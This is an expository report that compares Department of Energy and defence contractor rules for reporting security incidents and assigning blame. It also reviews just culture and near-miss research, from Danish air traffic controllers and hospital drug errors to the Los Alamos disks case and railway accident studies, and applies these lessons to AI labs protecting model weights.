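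The site can record its finding against a person as an *infraction* or a *violation*. An infraction usually means the employee mishandled classified information without causing a loss or potential compromise. A violation means that there was a loss or potential compromise, or that there could reasonably have been one and the employee was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

The inquiry official decides whether an infraction or violation is warranted. The employer decides on any reprimand, suspension or other discipline under the site's own policies. The inquiry official isn't responsible for recommending discipline, but must record in the report whether the employer imposed any.

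Under the 2023 headquarters procedure, by contrast, the inquiry officer recommended retraining, infractions and other discipline. The 2024 order describes its purpose only in general terms, as preventing harm to national security and reducing unacceptable risks. One advantage of the change is that staff may speak more openly to someone who has no say in their punishment.

### Fines for contractors

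The department can also fine the contractor. 10 CFR Part 824, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005), allows a fine of up to $187,668 for each violation of the rules on classified information. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The department can't fine the contractor's individual employees under this rule.

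A contractor can be fined for breaking a requirement even without proof that anyone saw the information. If the contractor broke no requirement, the Secretary of Energy can still order corrective action when something the contractor did, or failed to do, created a risk of loss. The contractor then faces a fine only if it disobeys the order. This power is useful for near-misses that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

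The contractor has 30 days to answer the department's first notice and can later ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. At the hearing, the department has to show that the violation probably happened and that the fine is appropriate. The judge considers how serious the violation was, how much the contractor was to blame, its record and its ability to pay.

The Department of Energy's enforcement policy promises contractors "positive incentives" for finding security problems early, reporting them fully, analysing their root causes and correcting them. The rule also provides for a lower fine when the contractor has reported the violation itself, according to the department's brochure *Title 10 Code of Federal Regulations Part 824*. But the enforcement policy is only guidance, and the department reserves the right to depart from it, so contractors have a weaker assurance than pilots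 who report mistakes to NASA.

The credit also goes to the contractor rather than to the employee who admitted the mistake, so the same admission could reduce the company's fine and lead to an infraction for the employee.

The future of these fines is uncertain. In 2026, the Department of Energy issued a fast-track rule, *Zero-Based Regulating*, under which Part 824 and many other regulations would expire unless the department extended them. It then withdrew the rule in favour of ordinary rulemaking, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. The department's parallel proposal, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), also lists Part 824.

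### What changed in August 2026

The department presents Order 470.7 as a move from uniform, prescriptive methods to what it calls risk-based security operations. It wants to match money and staff to the risks at each site, control costs, and remove burdens and delays that hinder its missions.

Each site must still run an incident programme that gives more attention to more significant events. But the site now develops its own criteria and methods and puts them in a security plan, which a federal official must approve. The order doesn't include categories A and B, the five-day and 90-day deadlines, the rules for inquiry officials or the four levels of fault. Sites can keep all of these in their plans, and many may do so to avoid rewriting procedures that work.

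The new order divides incidents into violations and infractions. A violation is an event in which a loss or compromise occurred or is suspected. An infraction is a breach of procedure that didn't lead to a loss or compromise but could if nobody corrects it. Under the 2024 order, these terms also described findings against people, and a harmless event could count as a violation if someone was at fault. A deliberate breach that exposed nothing was a violation under that order but appears to be an infraction under the new one.

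Defining the terms only by what happened could help to keep fixing the system separate from judging a person. It could also have the opposite effect if managers see "violation" in a report and assume that the employee named in it did something worse than an infraction.

The new definitions also make a failed break-in harder to classify. If the fence held, the staff followed procedure and no loss is suspected, the event seems to be neither an infraction nor a violation. The 2024 order listed tampering and break-ins as events that a site had to report. A site can add them to its plan, but the order no longer specifically requires this.

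Like the grid standard, the Energy Department lets each site write its own criteria, but it has two safeguards that should make its approach work better. A federal official must approve the plan in advance, and an approved plan has the force of a departmental order, so the department can fine a contractor that doesn't follow it. Officials at two sites could still approve different thresholds, which would make the sites' records hard to compare.

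### Companies that hold other agencies' secrets

The federal regulation 32 CFR 117.8, *Reporting requirements*, makes cleared contractors investigate and report security lapses and suspicious contacts. The Energy Department's new order cites the same rule for reports of lost or compromised secrets.

When a company learns of a security violation involving classified information, it must immediately begin a *preliminary inquiry* to establish the circumstances, including whether the information really was classified. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the company must promptly send an *initial report* to the agency that oversees its security. The rule sets no deadline in days, but each agency can add guidance on timing.

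After the investigation, the company sends a final report. It lists any new facts, the corrective action, and specific reasons for concluding that a compromise did or didn't occur. It also includes the full name and social security number of the person primarily responsible, that person's record of earlier incidents, and any disciplinary action taken.

The part of the rule on fault has the heading "Individual culpability reports", which suggests a separate document for serious cases. In fact, the company must include a statement about discipline in its final report whenever it can determine who was responsible. The report must also indicate whether the case involved any of three factors:

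- deliberate disregard of security requirements;
- negligence in handling classified material;
- a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgement, irresponsibility or carelessness, even if no act was deliberate.

These factors help the agency judge how serious the person's conduct was, but they don't determine whether the company has to name the person. The second factor is also broader than its equivalent in the Energy Department's 2024 order, which refers to *gross* negligence. A contractor could have to report ordinary carelessness as a sign of culpability under these rules, while the equivalent factor in the order covers only conduct close to recklessness.

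Companies must have a graduated scale of discipline, with heavier penalties for repeated lapses. They must also keep records that would reveal a pattern of carelessness or a possible insider threat.

The Defense Department also uses the terms "infraction" and "violation", but defines them differently. Under its manual on classified information, a lapse is an infraction if it didn't lead to a loss or compromise and couldn't reasonably be expected to. A negligent lapse that could be expected to expose secrets is a violation, even if none were exposed. Under the Energy Department's 2024 order, the same lapse would typically be an infraction. A lab that borrows these terms should define them itself, and anyone comparing the two departments' totals needs to check what each one counted.

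### An unlocked safe

Suppose a technician goes home at 6 p.m. without locking a safe that contains secret documents. A guard finds it unlocked at 9 p.m. All the documents are there, and nothing looks disturbed.

At an Energy Department laboratory under the 2024 order, the guard locks the safe and reports the lapse. The inquiry official checks the door log and finds that nobody entered the room between six and nine. The official concludes that there was no compromise but reports the lapse as a Category B procedural-interest incident, because improper storage is on the list of such incidents. A formal inquiry follows, even though the documents were never at much risk.

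The technician explains that a colleague called him away while he was putting the documents back, and he forgot about the safe. The official probably finds him negligent, and he gets an infraction. If he had tried to lock the safe but the bolt hadn't caught, the official would more likely call the lapse inadvertent, though he could still get an infraction for leaving classified documents unsecured. The official also discovers that nobody checks the safes at the end of the day, so the site introduces a checklist that a second person signs.

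A defence contractor begins a preliminary inquiry as soon as it learns of the unlocked safe. The door log again rules out a compromise, so the contractor doesn't have to send an initial report. It must still deal with the technician under its scale of discipline and keep a record of the lapse. The rule also requires a final report on an employee's culpability, and doesn't clearly limit this to cases with a suspected compromise. A cautious contractor might therefore report the technician to the government even without a compromise.

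The results change if the door log is missing:

| What the evidence shows | Energy Department, 2024 order | Energy Department, 2026 order | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows that nobody entered | Category B; formal inquiry; probably an infraction | Infraction; the site's plan determines the inquiry | Preliminary inquiry; no initial report |
| There is no log, but only cleared staff could enter | Probably Category B, since three hours is a limited time | Probably an infraction | Depends on whether the company suspects a compromise |
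| There is no log, and uncleared cleaners were in the room | Probably Category A, as a potential compromise; violation | Violation | Initial and final reports |

Investigating the last case more thoroughly is reasonable, because somebody may need to find out what the cleaners saw. But the technician made the same mistake in all three cases. Under the 2024 order, he gets a violation instead of an infraction in the last case because the log was missing and the cleaners came that evening, and he controlled neither.

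### Where the separation is weak

The 2024 order keeps inquiry officials out of disciplinary decisions, but it doesn't otherwise separate finding fault from finding causes. The same official looks for the broken safeguard and the responsible employee, and the final report on a Category A incident covers both. When the technician explains in an interview why he forgot the safe, his account helps the site improve its procedures but is also evidence against him.

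The order also requires the site, whenever possible, to assign responsibility to a person rather than to a position or an office. If it can't, but a manager allowed the conditions that led to the incident, the manager is responsible. This stops an organisation from blaming "the system" for everything, and it can mean that senior people are held responsible when they might otherwise escape blame. However, an investigator who must name somebody may be tempted to stop at the technician instead of asking the more useful question of why a site with hundreds of safes relied on each person's memory.

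The separation is weakest where it affects security clearances. A site must tell the office that handles clearances about any incident for which it found an employee responsible, even if it issued no infraction. The office can consider the lapse when it decides whether the employee should keep access to classified information. This could matter far more than a reprimand to someone whose job requires a clearance, and a lenient manager can't prevent it. Cleared companies must also report adverse information about their employees, even after an employee has left, but they can't base a report on rumour.

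Past lapses can also make a later one more serious. The 2024 order's definition of gross negligence includes acts that weren't deliberate but fit a recent or recurring pattern of carelessness. If the technician leaves the safe open again the following month, the inquiry official could count the first infraction toward such a pattern, find him grossly negligent and issue a violation, even if the log again shows that nobody entered.

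The department has good reason to tell the people who grant clearances about repeated carelessness. AI labs would have the same problem with an engineer who keeps leaving weights exposed, since someone has to decide whether she should still have access. But the department could detect a pattern without sending every isolated mistake to the clearance office. The incident programme could count lapses and notify the office after a set number, or at once if a lapse was reckless or deliberate.

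A lab could also split the report in two. The engineers who have to fix the failed safeguards would get an account of them without names, and a manager who had no part in the inquiry would get a separate file on the employee. An older Department of Defense regulation included part of this arrangement. If an inquiry showed that defects in the regulation's procedures had contributed to a compromise, the results had to go to the office in charge of the policy, which could change the procedures for everyone.

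## Whether fear of punishment reduces reporting

The case for confidential reporting, which keeps names out of the engineers' report, depends heavily on the assumption that staff would otherwise hide their mistakes. The case for mandatory reports depends on it less, because logs can reveal many failed attempts even if staff don't cooperate.

### How just culture assigns blame

A *just culture* is a policy of punishing reckless or deliberate acts but not honest errors. The psychologist James Reason argues for it in his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group. He preferred it to the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s, which he thought left people who wilfully did dangerous things unchallenged and gave managers no way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He also writes that aviation organisations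 seem to judge only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events as culpable. If that is right, staff could report most of their mistakes safely.

David Marx, another early writer on the subject, distinguished four kinds of behaviour. Applied to a folder of model weights that an engineer leaves open to the internet, they look like this:

- **Human error**: she clicks on the wrong setting.
- **Negligence**: she doesn't check who can open the folder, although a careful engineer would have.
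- **Recklessness**: she knows that outsiders can open it, but leaves it that way to save time.
- **Intentional violation**: she opens it so that a friend can copy the weights.

A shorter version has three categories: errors, at-risk acts (risky choices) and recklessness. Under Marx's preferred policy, an employer punishes people for risks they knowingly took, so the engineer who should have checked but didn't realise the danger would not be punished. This is more lenient than the rules for defence contractors, which treat ordinary negligence as a sign of culpability.

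Reason turned the idea into a series of questions about each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of drugs or alcohol?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure, and was the procedure clear and workable?
4. Would a well-motivated colleague with the same competence and qualifications have made the same mistake in the same circumstances?
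5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or counselling, even if they aren't to blame.

The fourth question, known as the *substitution test*, is whether an equally qualified person could have made the same mistake in similar circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. If not, the employer should consider whether poor training or inexperience explains the mistake before calling it negligence.

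Security teams can sometimes use data to judge whether someone who made a mistake was more careless than their colleagues. If attackers sent the same fake login page to forty engineers and fifteen typed in their passwords, it is hard to argue that any one of the fifteen was unusually careless. This comparison works less well when a whole team has a bad habit. An engineer who leaves weights in an open folder because everyone does would seem no more careless than the rest, and the lab would need to deal with the managers who tolerated the habit.

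Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, is known for asking who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. European Air Traffic Management's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022) asks the same question and concedes that this line can also undermine a just culture. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake may agree with the policy but not trust the person who applies it, who might be the security chief whose own controls failed. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests a panel that includes safety, operations, management and personnel staff, and recommends that the department that collects reports have no power to punish.

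Some people in aviation think even this approach focuses too much on blame. ICAO/IFATCA's *Retributive vs. Restorative Just Culture* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes the division into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness as "retributive" because its aim is still to punish the offender.

### Denmark's air traffic controllers

In 2000, the chairman of the Danish Air Traffic Controllers Association said on prime-time television that fear of sanctions kept controllers from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, particularly if the controllers were partly at fault (SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). Parliament passed a new law the following year.

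Under this law, a controller who reports an incident within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined based on the report. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who breaks the promise of confidentiality commits an offence, but so does a controller who fails to report.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase greatly overstates the effect on any one kind of incident, because the new system also collected reports of small deviations from procedure and technical malfunctions, which controllers had rarely reported before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This roughly threefold increase is a much better measure of whether controllers became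 more willing to report the same kind of event.

Pilots had already been filing reports under an older system that didn't protect them from prosecution or publicity. The number of their reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). That is a large increase, but far smaller than 65-fold.

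The cause of the increases is also unclear, because reporting became mandatory, confidential and non-punitive at the same time. Naviair also set up an investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers file electronically, and gave them feedback on their reports. Any of these changes could have led to more reports, and no comparison group of controllers got only some of them. The Danish figures are good evidence that the changes as a whole increased reporting, but not of how much of the increase came from removing the fear of punishment.

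The rules also made it riskier to keep quiet. Pilots and controllers both have to report, so a pilot may report an incident that a controller caused. According to SKYbrary, this doesn't incriminate the controller as long as she reports it too. Denmark removed the penalty for most mistakes but kept one for concealing them. A lab could do the same with the engineer who typed in her password, because she knows that the lab may find the mistake in its logs even if she says nothing.

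Naviair can also retrain controllers or take them off duty, but only for safety, not as punishment. The investigators can give a reporter's name to management if the case raises doubts about competence or involves gross negligence or substance abuse. Similarly, a lab could suspend an engineer's access to the weights while she retrains, although she might see this as punishment even if the lab says it isn't.

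*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* claims more generally that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports. Its evidence includes an account of the Danish reform, so the claim isn't independent of the Danish case. Organisations whose reforms failed may also be less likely to write about them.

### Edmondson's hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership seemed to make more drug errors, the opposite of what she had expected.

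Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. The rate of errors that harmed patients or could have done so ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. She also sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied.

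The units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher detected error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to reveal their errors. Three other results support her:

- For errors that investigators learned about only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
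- Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented showed no relationship with the unit characteristics she tested. This makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had more vulnerable patients.
- A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

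In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse in one of the more punitive units Edmondson studied said that after a mistake she was made to feel like a misbehaving two-year-old. Edmondson told the magazine that the differences between units came from small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than from hospital-wide culture. If labs are similar, a promise from the chief executive may do little for an engineer whose own manager humiliates people.

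Edmondson acknowledged that her data couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones. The study covered only eight units, so one unusual unit could change the results considerably. The survey item closest to fear of punishment was whether mistakes were held against people, and its correlation with error rates was 0.44, which wasn't statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about leadership and openness in general than about formal sanctions. Managers also weren't assigned to units at random, so something else about the units could explain both the openness and the reports.

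*Do leadership style, unit climate, and safety climate contribute to safe medication practices?* (Farag, Tullai-McGuinness and Anthony, 2017), a later survey that asked about punishment more directly, found that nurses who saw the response to errors as non-punitive said they were more willing to report them. But it surveyed nurses only once and relied on their own account of their willingness. Nurses who like their workplace may answer both questions favourably.

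### The case for sanctions in security

The hospital and aviation studies mostly concern people who want to prevent harm. A lab also has to worry about an employee who wants to steal the weights, and a rule that encourages nurses to speak up could give him an excuse. If he realised that a colleague had seen him copy part of the weights to a personal drive, he could immediately file a report saying he had selected the wrong destination.

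A just culture policy wouldn't protect him if investigators knew the truth, because it excludes deliberate acts. But Reason's first question, whether the person intended the consequences, may be the hardest to answer in a security inquiry. Filing a report should therefore only prevent investigators from using his own account against him. They should remain free to use the logs, the drive and the colleague's testimony, much as American aviation regulators can still act on radar data after a pilot has filed a report. A lab could also suspend his access during the inquiry without deciding whether he is guilty.

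A second argument for sanctions is that they make people more careful. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide quotes the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which says the prospect of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care before acting. The guide also quotes the legal scholars Robinson and Grall, who reply that negligent people are unaware of the risk, so the threat arguably can't deter them.

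An engineer thinking of sharing her password to save ten minutes may decide against it if she knows that someone was fired for doing so. The threat of being fired is much less likely to stop her from misreading a web address, although it may make her check addresses more often. Once she has done either, however, the threat gives her a reason to hide it. The case for punishment is therefore strongest when staff knowingly take a risk, as long as they can tell in advance which acts count as knowing risks.

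### Los Alamos in 2004

In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that two classified computer disks were missing. It had already stopped some work over an earlier loss (Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*). The director, Pete Nanos, quickly warned that those involved could lose their jobs, saying in a statement, "If you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here" (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

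A week after the disks were reported missing, a laser partially blinded a student. Nanos then stopped all but critical work. According to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004), the laboratory suspended 19 employees over the disks and four over the laser. A spokesman explained that managers saw the loss of the disks as wilful disregard of the rules but had considered earlier lapses unintentional.

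By September, five of the 23 had lost or were about to lose their jobs, three of them over the disks. Seven others faced lesser penalties, one was still on leave, and ten returned to work without a finding of wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab Cost 5 Their Jobs*). By then there were unconfirmed reports that no disks were missing, and the head of a watchdog group asked why people were being fired.

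The missing Los Alamos disks had never existed. The Energy Department found that staff had recorded bar codes for disks that nobody had made, and an FBI investigation supported this (Hoffman, 2005, *Los Alamos missing disks never existed*). The department's nuclear security agency cut the fee of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million.

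GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that the employees responsible for the bar codes later falsified inventory records to cover up the error, so the dismissals may not have been punishment for a harmless mistake alone. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) A just culture policy would distinguish the original error, which may have been honest, from the falsification, which was deliberate. The laboratory didn't say what each of the dismissed employees had done, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the same distinction.

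Supporters of just culture could plausibly argue that fear led employees to falsify records to hide a clerical error. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the subcommittee's chairman said that managers had retaliated against employees who uncovered earlier fraud and theft. But GAO doesn't give the employees' motive for falsifying the records or say whether they did so before or after Nanos threatened dismissals, so the case can't show that his threats caused the cover-up. He made the threats before anyone had established whether the disks existed, which gave a person who knew the truth another reason to keep quiet.

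An early admission might have saved a lot of money. The laboratory estimated the cost of the stoppage at $121 million, and the nuclear security agency put the upper bound at $370 million, although GAO considered neither figure accurate. Several serious accidents at the laboratory had also contributed to the stoppage.

The stoppage also had benefits. Teams identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, including over 400 that the laboratory had to deal with before work could resume. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults. Staff raised many of these concerns while colleagues were being suspended or losing their jobs, which suggests that fear doesn't always silence people. However, listing hazards in a review that management has ordered is much easier than admitting one's own mistake. The vaults would also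 have made disks easier to track even if nobody had been dismissed.

Later events don't settle the argument either. In June 2005, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them didn't tell management for seven weeks, even though he had been in hospital. He may have feared the consequences, or he may have found safety rules too cumbersome, an attitude that laboratory officials described to GAO. In 2006, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The dismissals didn't prevent these incidents, but there is no way to know how many others they prevented.

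### An experiment in a security setting

Labs could test the effect of sanctions more directly than hospitals can. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails. These companies know who typed in a password, so they can calculate what share of those people reported it. This would solve Edmondson's main problem, because researchers would count mistakes separately from reports.

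A lab, or preferably several labs together, could randomly assign teams to four groups. Two groups would be required to report mistakes and two would only be encouraged to. Within each pair, one group would get a written promise that honest mistakes wouldn't lead to discipline, while the other stayed under the existing disciplinary policy. This would separate the effect of protection from the effect of mandatory reporting, which can't be separated in the Danish reform. Assigning whole teams makes sense because colleagues talk to one another and share a manager, but the experiment would then need many teams.

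The number of reports alone wouldn't show which policy is better, since sanctions might also reduce mistakes. The lab should care most about the compromised passwords that it doesn't hear about. With invented numbers for 1,000 employees, the results might be:

| Policy | Type in their password | Report it | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for honest mistakes | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Sanctions that deter a few mistakes | 80 | 40 | 40 |
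| Sanctions that deter many mistakes | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, sanctions prevent a fifth of the mistakes but leave the lab with more compromised passwords that it doesn't know about. In the third, sanctions reduce both the mistakes and the compromised passwords the lab doesn't know about, even though only half of those who make a mistake report it. If real results looked like the third row, supporters of confidential reporting would have to reconsider. The researchers should also measure how quickly people report, because a warning after ten minutes is far more useful than one after three days.

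People may be less afraid to admit falling for a fake email than to admit exposing real weights, so the experiment should include more serious mistakes. For example, the lab could leave a convincing dummy file of weights in an open folder and record whether the people who find it report it.

It would be much harder to study whether thieves are deterred, because attempted thefts by staff are presumably rare. But a lab could test whether a thief could use the protection to avoid punishment. It could ask a trusted employee to copy dummy weights and then report the copying as an accident, without telling the investigators that it was a test. If the investigators repeatedly accepted such reports despite having the logs, the lab would have a good reason to narrow the protection.

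## What failed attempts reveal and how many reports a threshold produces

Even if staff report every mistake, reading the reports is worth the work only if near-misses help a lab understand the losses it wants to prevent. The usual reason for thinking they do is the *common cause hypothesis*, which holds that near-misses and accidents have the same kinds of causes. If it is true, an organisation that fixes the causes of its near-misses will also prevent some accidents.

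### Heinrich's ratio

The idea of learning from less serious accidents goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. A factory that studies only disabling injuries therefore misses what it could learn from the other 329 accidents.

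Later researchers found very different ratios, as Wright (2002) recounts in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*. Bird, who analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, counted 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. A study of West German records estimated 70,000 near-accidents for every death. The ratio also depends on the type of work. Railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near-miss or a fatal accident, with little in between. Attempts to steal model weights may have a similar pattern, since a thief either gets a usable copy or doesn't.

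Wright mainly criticizes people on both sides of the debate for confusing the ratio with the claim about causes. If a factory has 300 harmless slips on its stairs for every explosion, the ratio is 300 to 1, but better handrails won't prevent explosions. The safety researcher Hale found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at one Dutch chemical plant came from activities such as walking around and using the stairs. Another study of chemical plants found little or no correlation between such injuries and accidents in which chemicals escaped.

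Heinrich did have separate evidence about causes. He classified 50,000 accidents and found much the same mix of causes whether or not anyone was hurt. But he gave each accident only one cause, seems to have done all the classifying himself, and reported no check by a second person. Later editions of his book left the analysis out.

The 1980 edition rejected the hypothesis, pointing out that electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Wright thinks this edition repeated the confusion between ratios and causes. Still, someone who studied only minor injuries would hardly notice electricity, even though it is one of the main causes of death. Similarly, a lab could learn a lot about fraudulent email from its near-misses but very little about theft by trusted staff.

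### Tests on the railways

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused only damage, and 198 were near-misses. She read each report and coded its causes using a list of 21, including fatigue, inattention and poor maintenance. Because the company investigated serious accidents more thoroughly, and so tended to find more causes for them, she compared each cause's share of the total rather than the raw counts.

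For 18 of the 21 causes, she found no significant difference between near-misses and more serious events. The other three were more common in the serious ones:

| Cause | Share of causes, deaths and injuries | Share of causes, near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Knowledge-based errors (misunderstanding an unfamiliar situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |

Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. The three differences may be real, or they may come from how people investigated the events. Most of the near-miss reports came from drivers, who may not realise that they misunderstood a situation, while managers running a formal inquiry expect to find faults in training and procedures. If the second explanation is right, the near-misses had these causes too, but nobody looked hard enough to find them. An engineer who reports a fake login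 page can describe what she saw but probably can't explain why the lab's procedures made the page believable.

The 18 out of 21 result is weaker support than it appears, because with only 17 deaths and injuries the test could easily miss a real difference. Wright also designed the list of causes and did the coding, although she checked its reliability with other coders. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) returned to the comparison in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined trains that had passed a red signal on Dutch railways and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near-misses. These results are encouraging, but they all come from one industry.

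Hale suggested a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which only near-misses that could have become serious share causes with serious accidents. This fits a lab better than Heinrich's version, since an outsider who gets past the password check is much closer to the weights than one scanning the network for open ports.

People find it hard to judge which incidents could have become serious. When British railway staff rated the potential consequences of incidents they had reported to a confidential system, they said that a third could have killed someone. Wright thinks they may have wanted to be taken seriously, or may have imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators then tried their own rating scale, which also proved unreliable. A lab would do better to ask staff something they can check, such as how many working barriers remained between the outsider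 and the weights.

### When people read a near-miss as a success

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), using stories and games about space missions. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who made the same decisions in every version of a story, but whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success. In another, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it, and those who knew about earlier near-misses were more willing to keep driving.

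A lab could react in the same way to the stolen password. The refused login shows that the phone check works, so a security team might reasonably become more confident in it. But a fake page also fooled an engineer, and the lab now has one fewer barrier than it thought. A team that remembers only that the phone check worked may postpone the repair. The experiments don't show how strong this tendency is among security professionals, who are used to thinking about what an attacker will try next.

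Investors may encourage the optimistic reading. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which investors valued companies more highly after a ransomware near-miss than when there had been no attack. That gives a company a reason to publicise the attacks it stops, as Palo Alto Networks did with its SolarWinds intrusion, but not to dwell on how far the attackers got.

The risk is greatest when an attack fails by luck, as when an attacker writes malicious software for a newer version of a program than the lab runs. Van Steen and colleagues advise organisations to work out whether such luck is likely to last. The lab may deliberately use a mix of systems to make attacks harder, in which case the protection will last. Or an update may have failed, in which case the lab will lose its protection as soon as someone fixes the update. A simple precaution would be to include in every near-miss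 report what the attacker would have reached if the last barrier had failed.

### When the attacker adapts

The number of near-misses is a poor measure of safety because an attacker who fails with one method can try another, whereas a red signal stays where it is when drivers learn to look out for it. If a lab trains its engineers to recognise fake login pages and then sees fewer refused logins, attackers may have given up, or they may have found a way in that nobody has noticed.

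The railway tests can't show how much this matters, because Wright excluded incidents involving the public's behaviour, including vandalism and trespass, which are the closest thing on a railway to an attack. This exclusion removed 34 of the 194 incidents she identified in the confidential reports.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test in computer security. *Learning From Safety Science* (Ebert and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, considers which features an incident reporting system needs. According to van Steen and colleagues, the review argues for including near-misses from the design stage but finds that the field has only examples of them, not a clear definition. Van Steen and colleagues offer a classification and a research agenda, but no data. They add that existing datasets mostly cover successful attacks and malicious software, so researchers would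 have little data for comparing the causes of near-misses and breaches.

Causes on the defender's side are the most likely to carry over from a near-miss to a later attack. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world until the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that it was trying to contact. Van Steen and colleagues count this as a near-miss for organisations it hadn't yet reached. Registering an address works only against software that checks for one, and an attacker can remove the check. But an organisation that used the near-miss to find out which of its machines were exposed would be better prepared for other attackers too.

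Staff can also supply information that logs don't contain. Van Steen and colleagues suggest asking employees who report a fraudulent email what made them suspicious, which might be an unusual phrase or a topic the supposed sender wouldn't normally discuss with them. A lab could use the answers to train others, although attackers will improve their phrasing too.

A lab knows about only the near-misses it detected, and these probably come disproportionately from clumsy attackers. Companies take 181 days on average to discover a data breach, according to an IBM report that van Steen and colleagues cite. A state intelligence service that is good at staying hidden may leave no near-misses before it succeeds. The thousands of crude attempts that a lab blocks could then be like the injuries on the stairs of the chemical plant, common and worth preventing but of little help in predicting the disaster.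 Near-misses still deserve attention, but this is a good reason to concentrate on the few attempts that got far.

### A worked example

The work of handling near-misses depends on how many events meet the threshold. The following numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

A lab's monitoring produces 10,000 alerts in a month. Twenty of them are serious, meaning that a thorough investigation would find a real attempt that got close to something valuable. The other 9,980 are harmless or trivial. The lab can't investigate all of them, so it needs a filter to decide which ones become reports. It can choose a loose filter or a strict one:

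| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious alerts that it catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other alerts that it lets through | 5% | 0.2% |
| Serious alerts among the reports | 18 | 12 |
| Other alerts among the reports | 499 | 20 |
| Total reports | 517 | 32 |
| Serious alerts missed | 2 | 8 |

The loose filter passes only one harmless alert in 20, but harmless alerts are so common that they still make up over 96 percent of the reports. With the strict filter, more than a third of the reports are serious, but the lab misses eight serious alerts instead of two.

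The loose filter produces 485 more reports than the strict one and catches six more serious events, or about 81 extra reports per additional event. If an analyst needs an hour per report, finding each additional event takes about two weeks of work. That time is well spent if the event reveals an open route to the weights, but hard to justify if it is another fake login page of a familiar kind.

This assumes that analysts stay alert. Van Steen and colleagues note that alert fatigue can overshadow incident reporting in cybersecurity, and someone who has just dismissed 40 harmless reports may dismiss the next one too quickly. If analysts recognise all 12 serious events in the short pile but fatigue makes them overlook more than six of the 18 in the long one, the lab is worse off with the loose filter.

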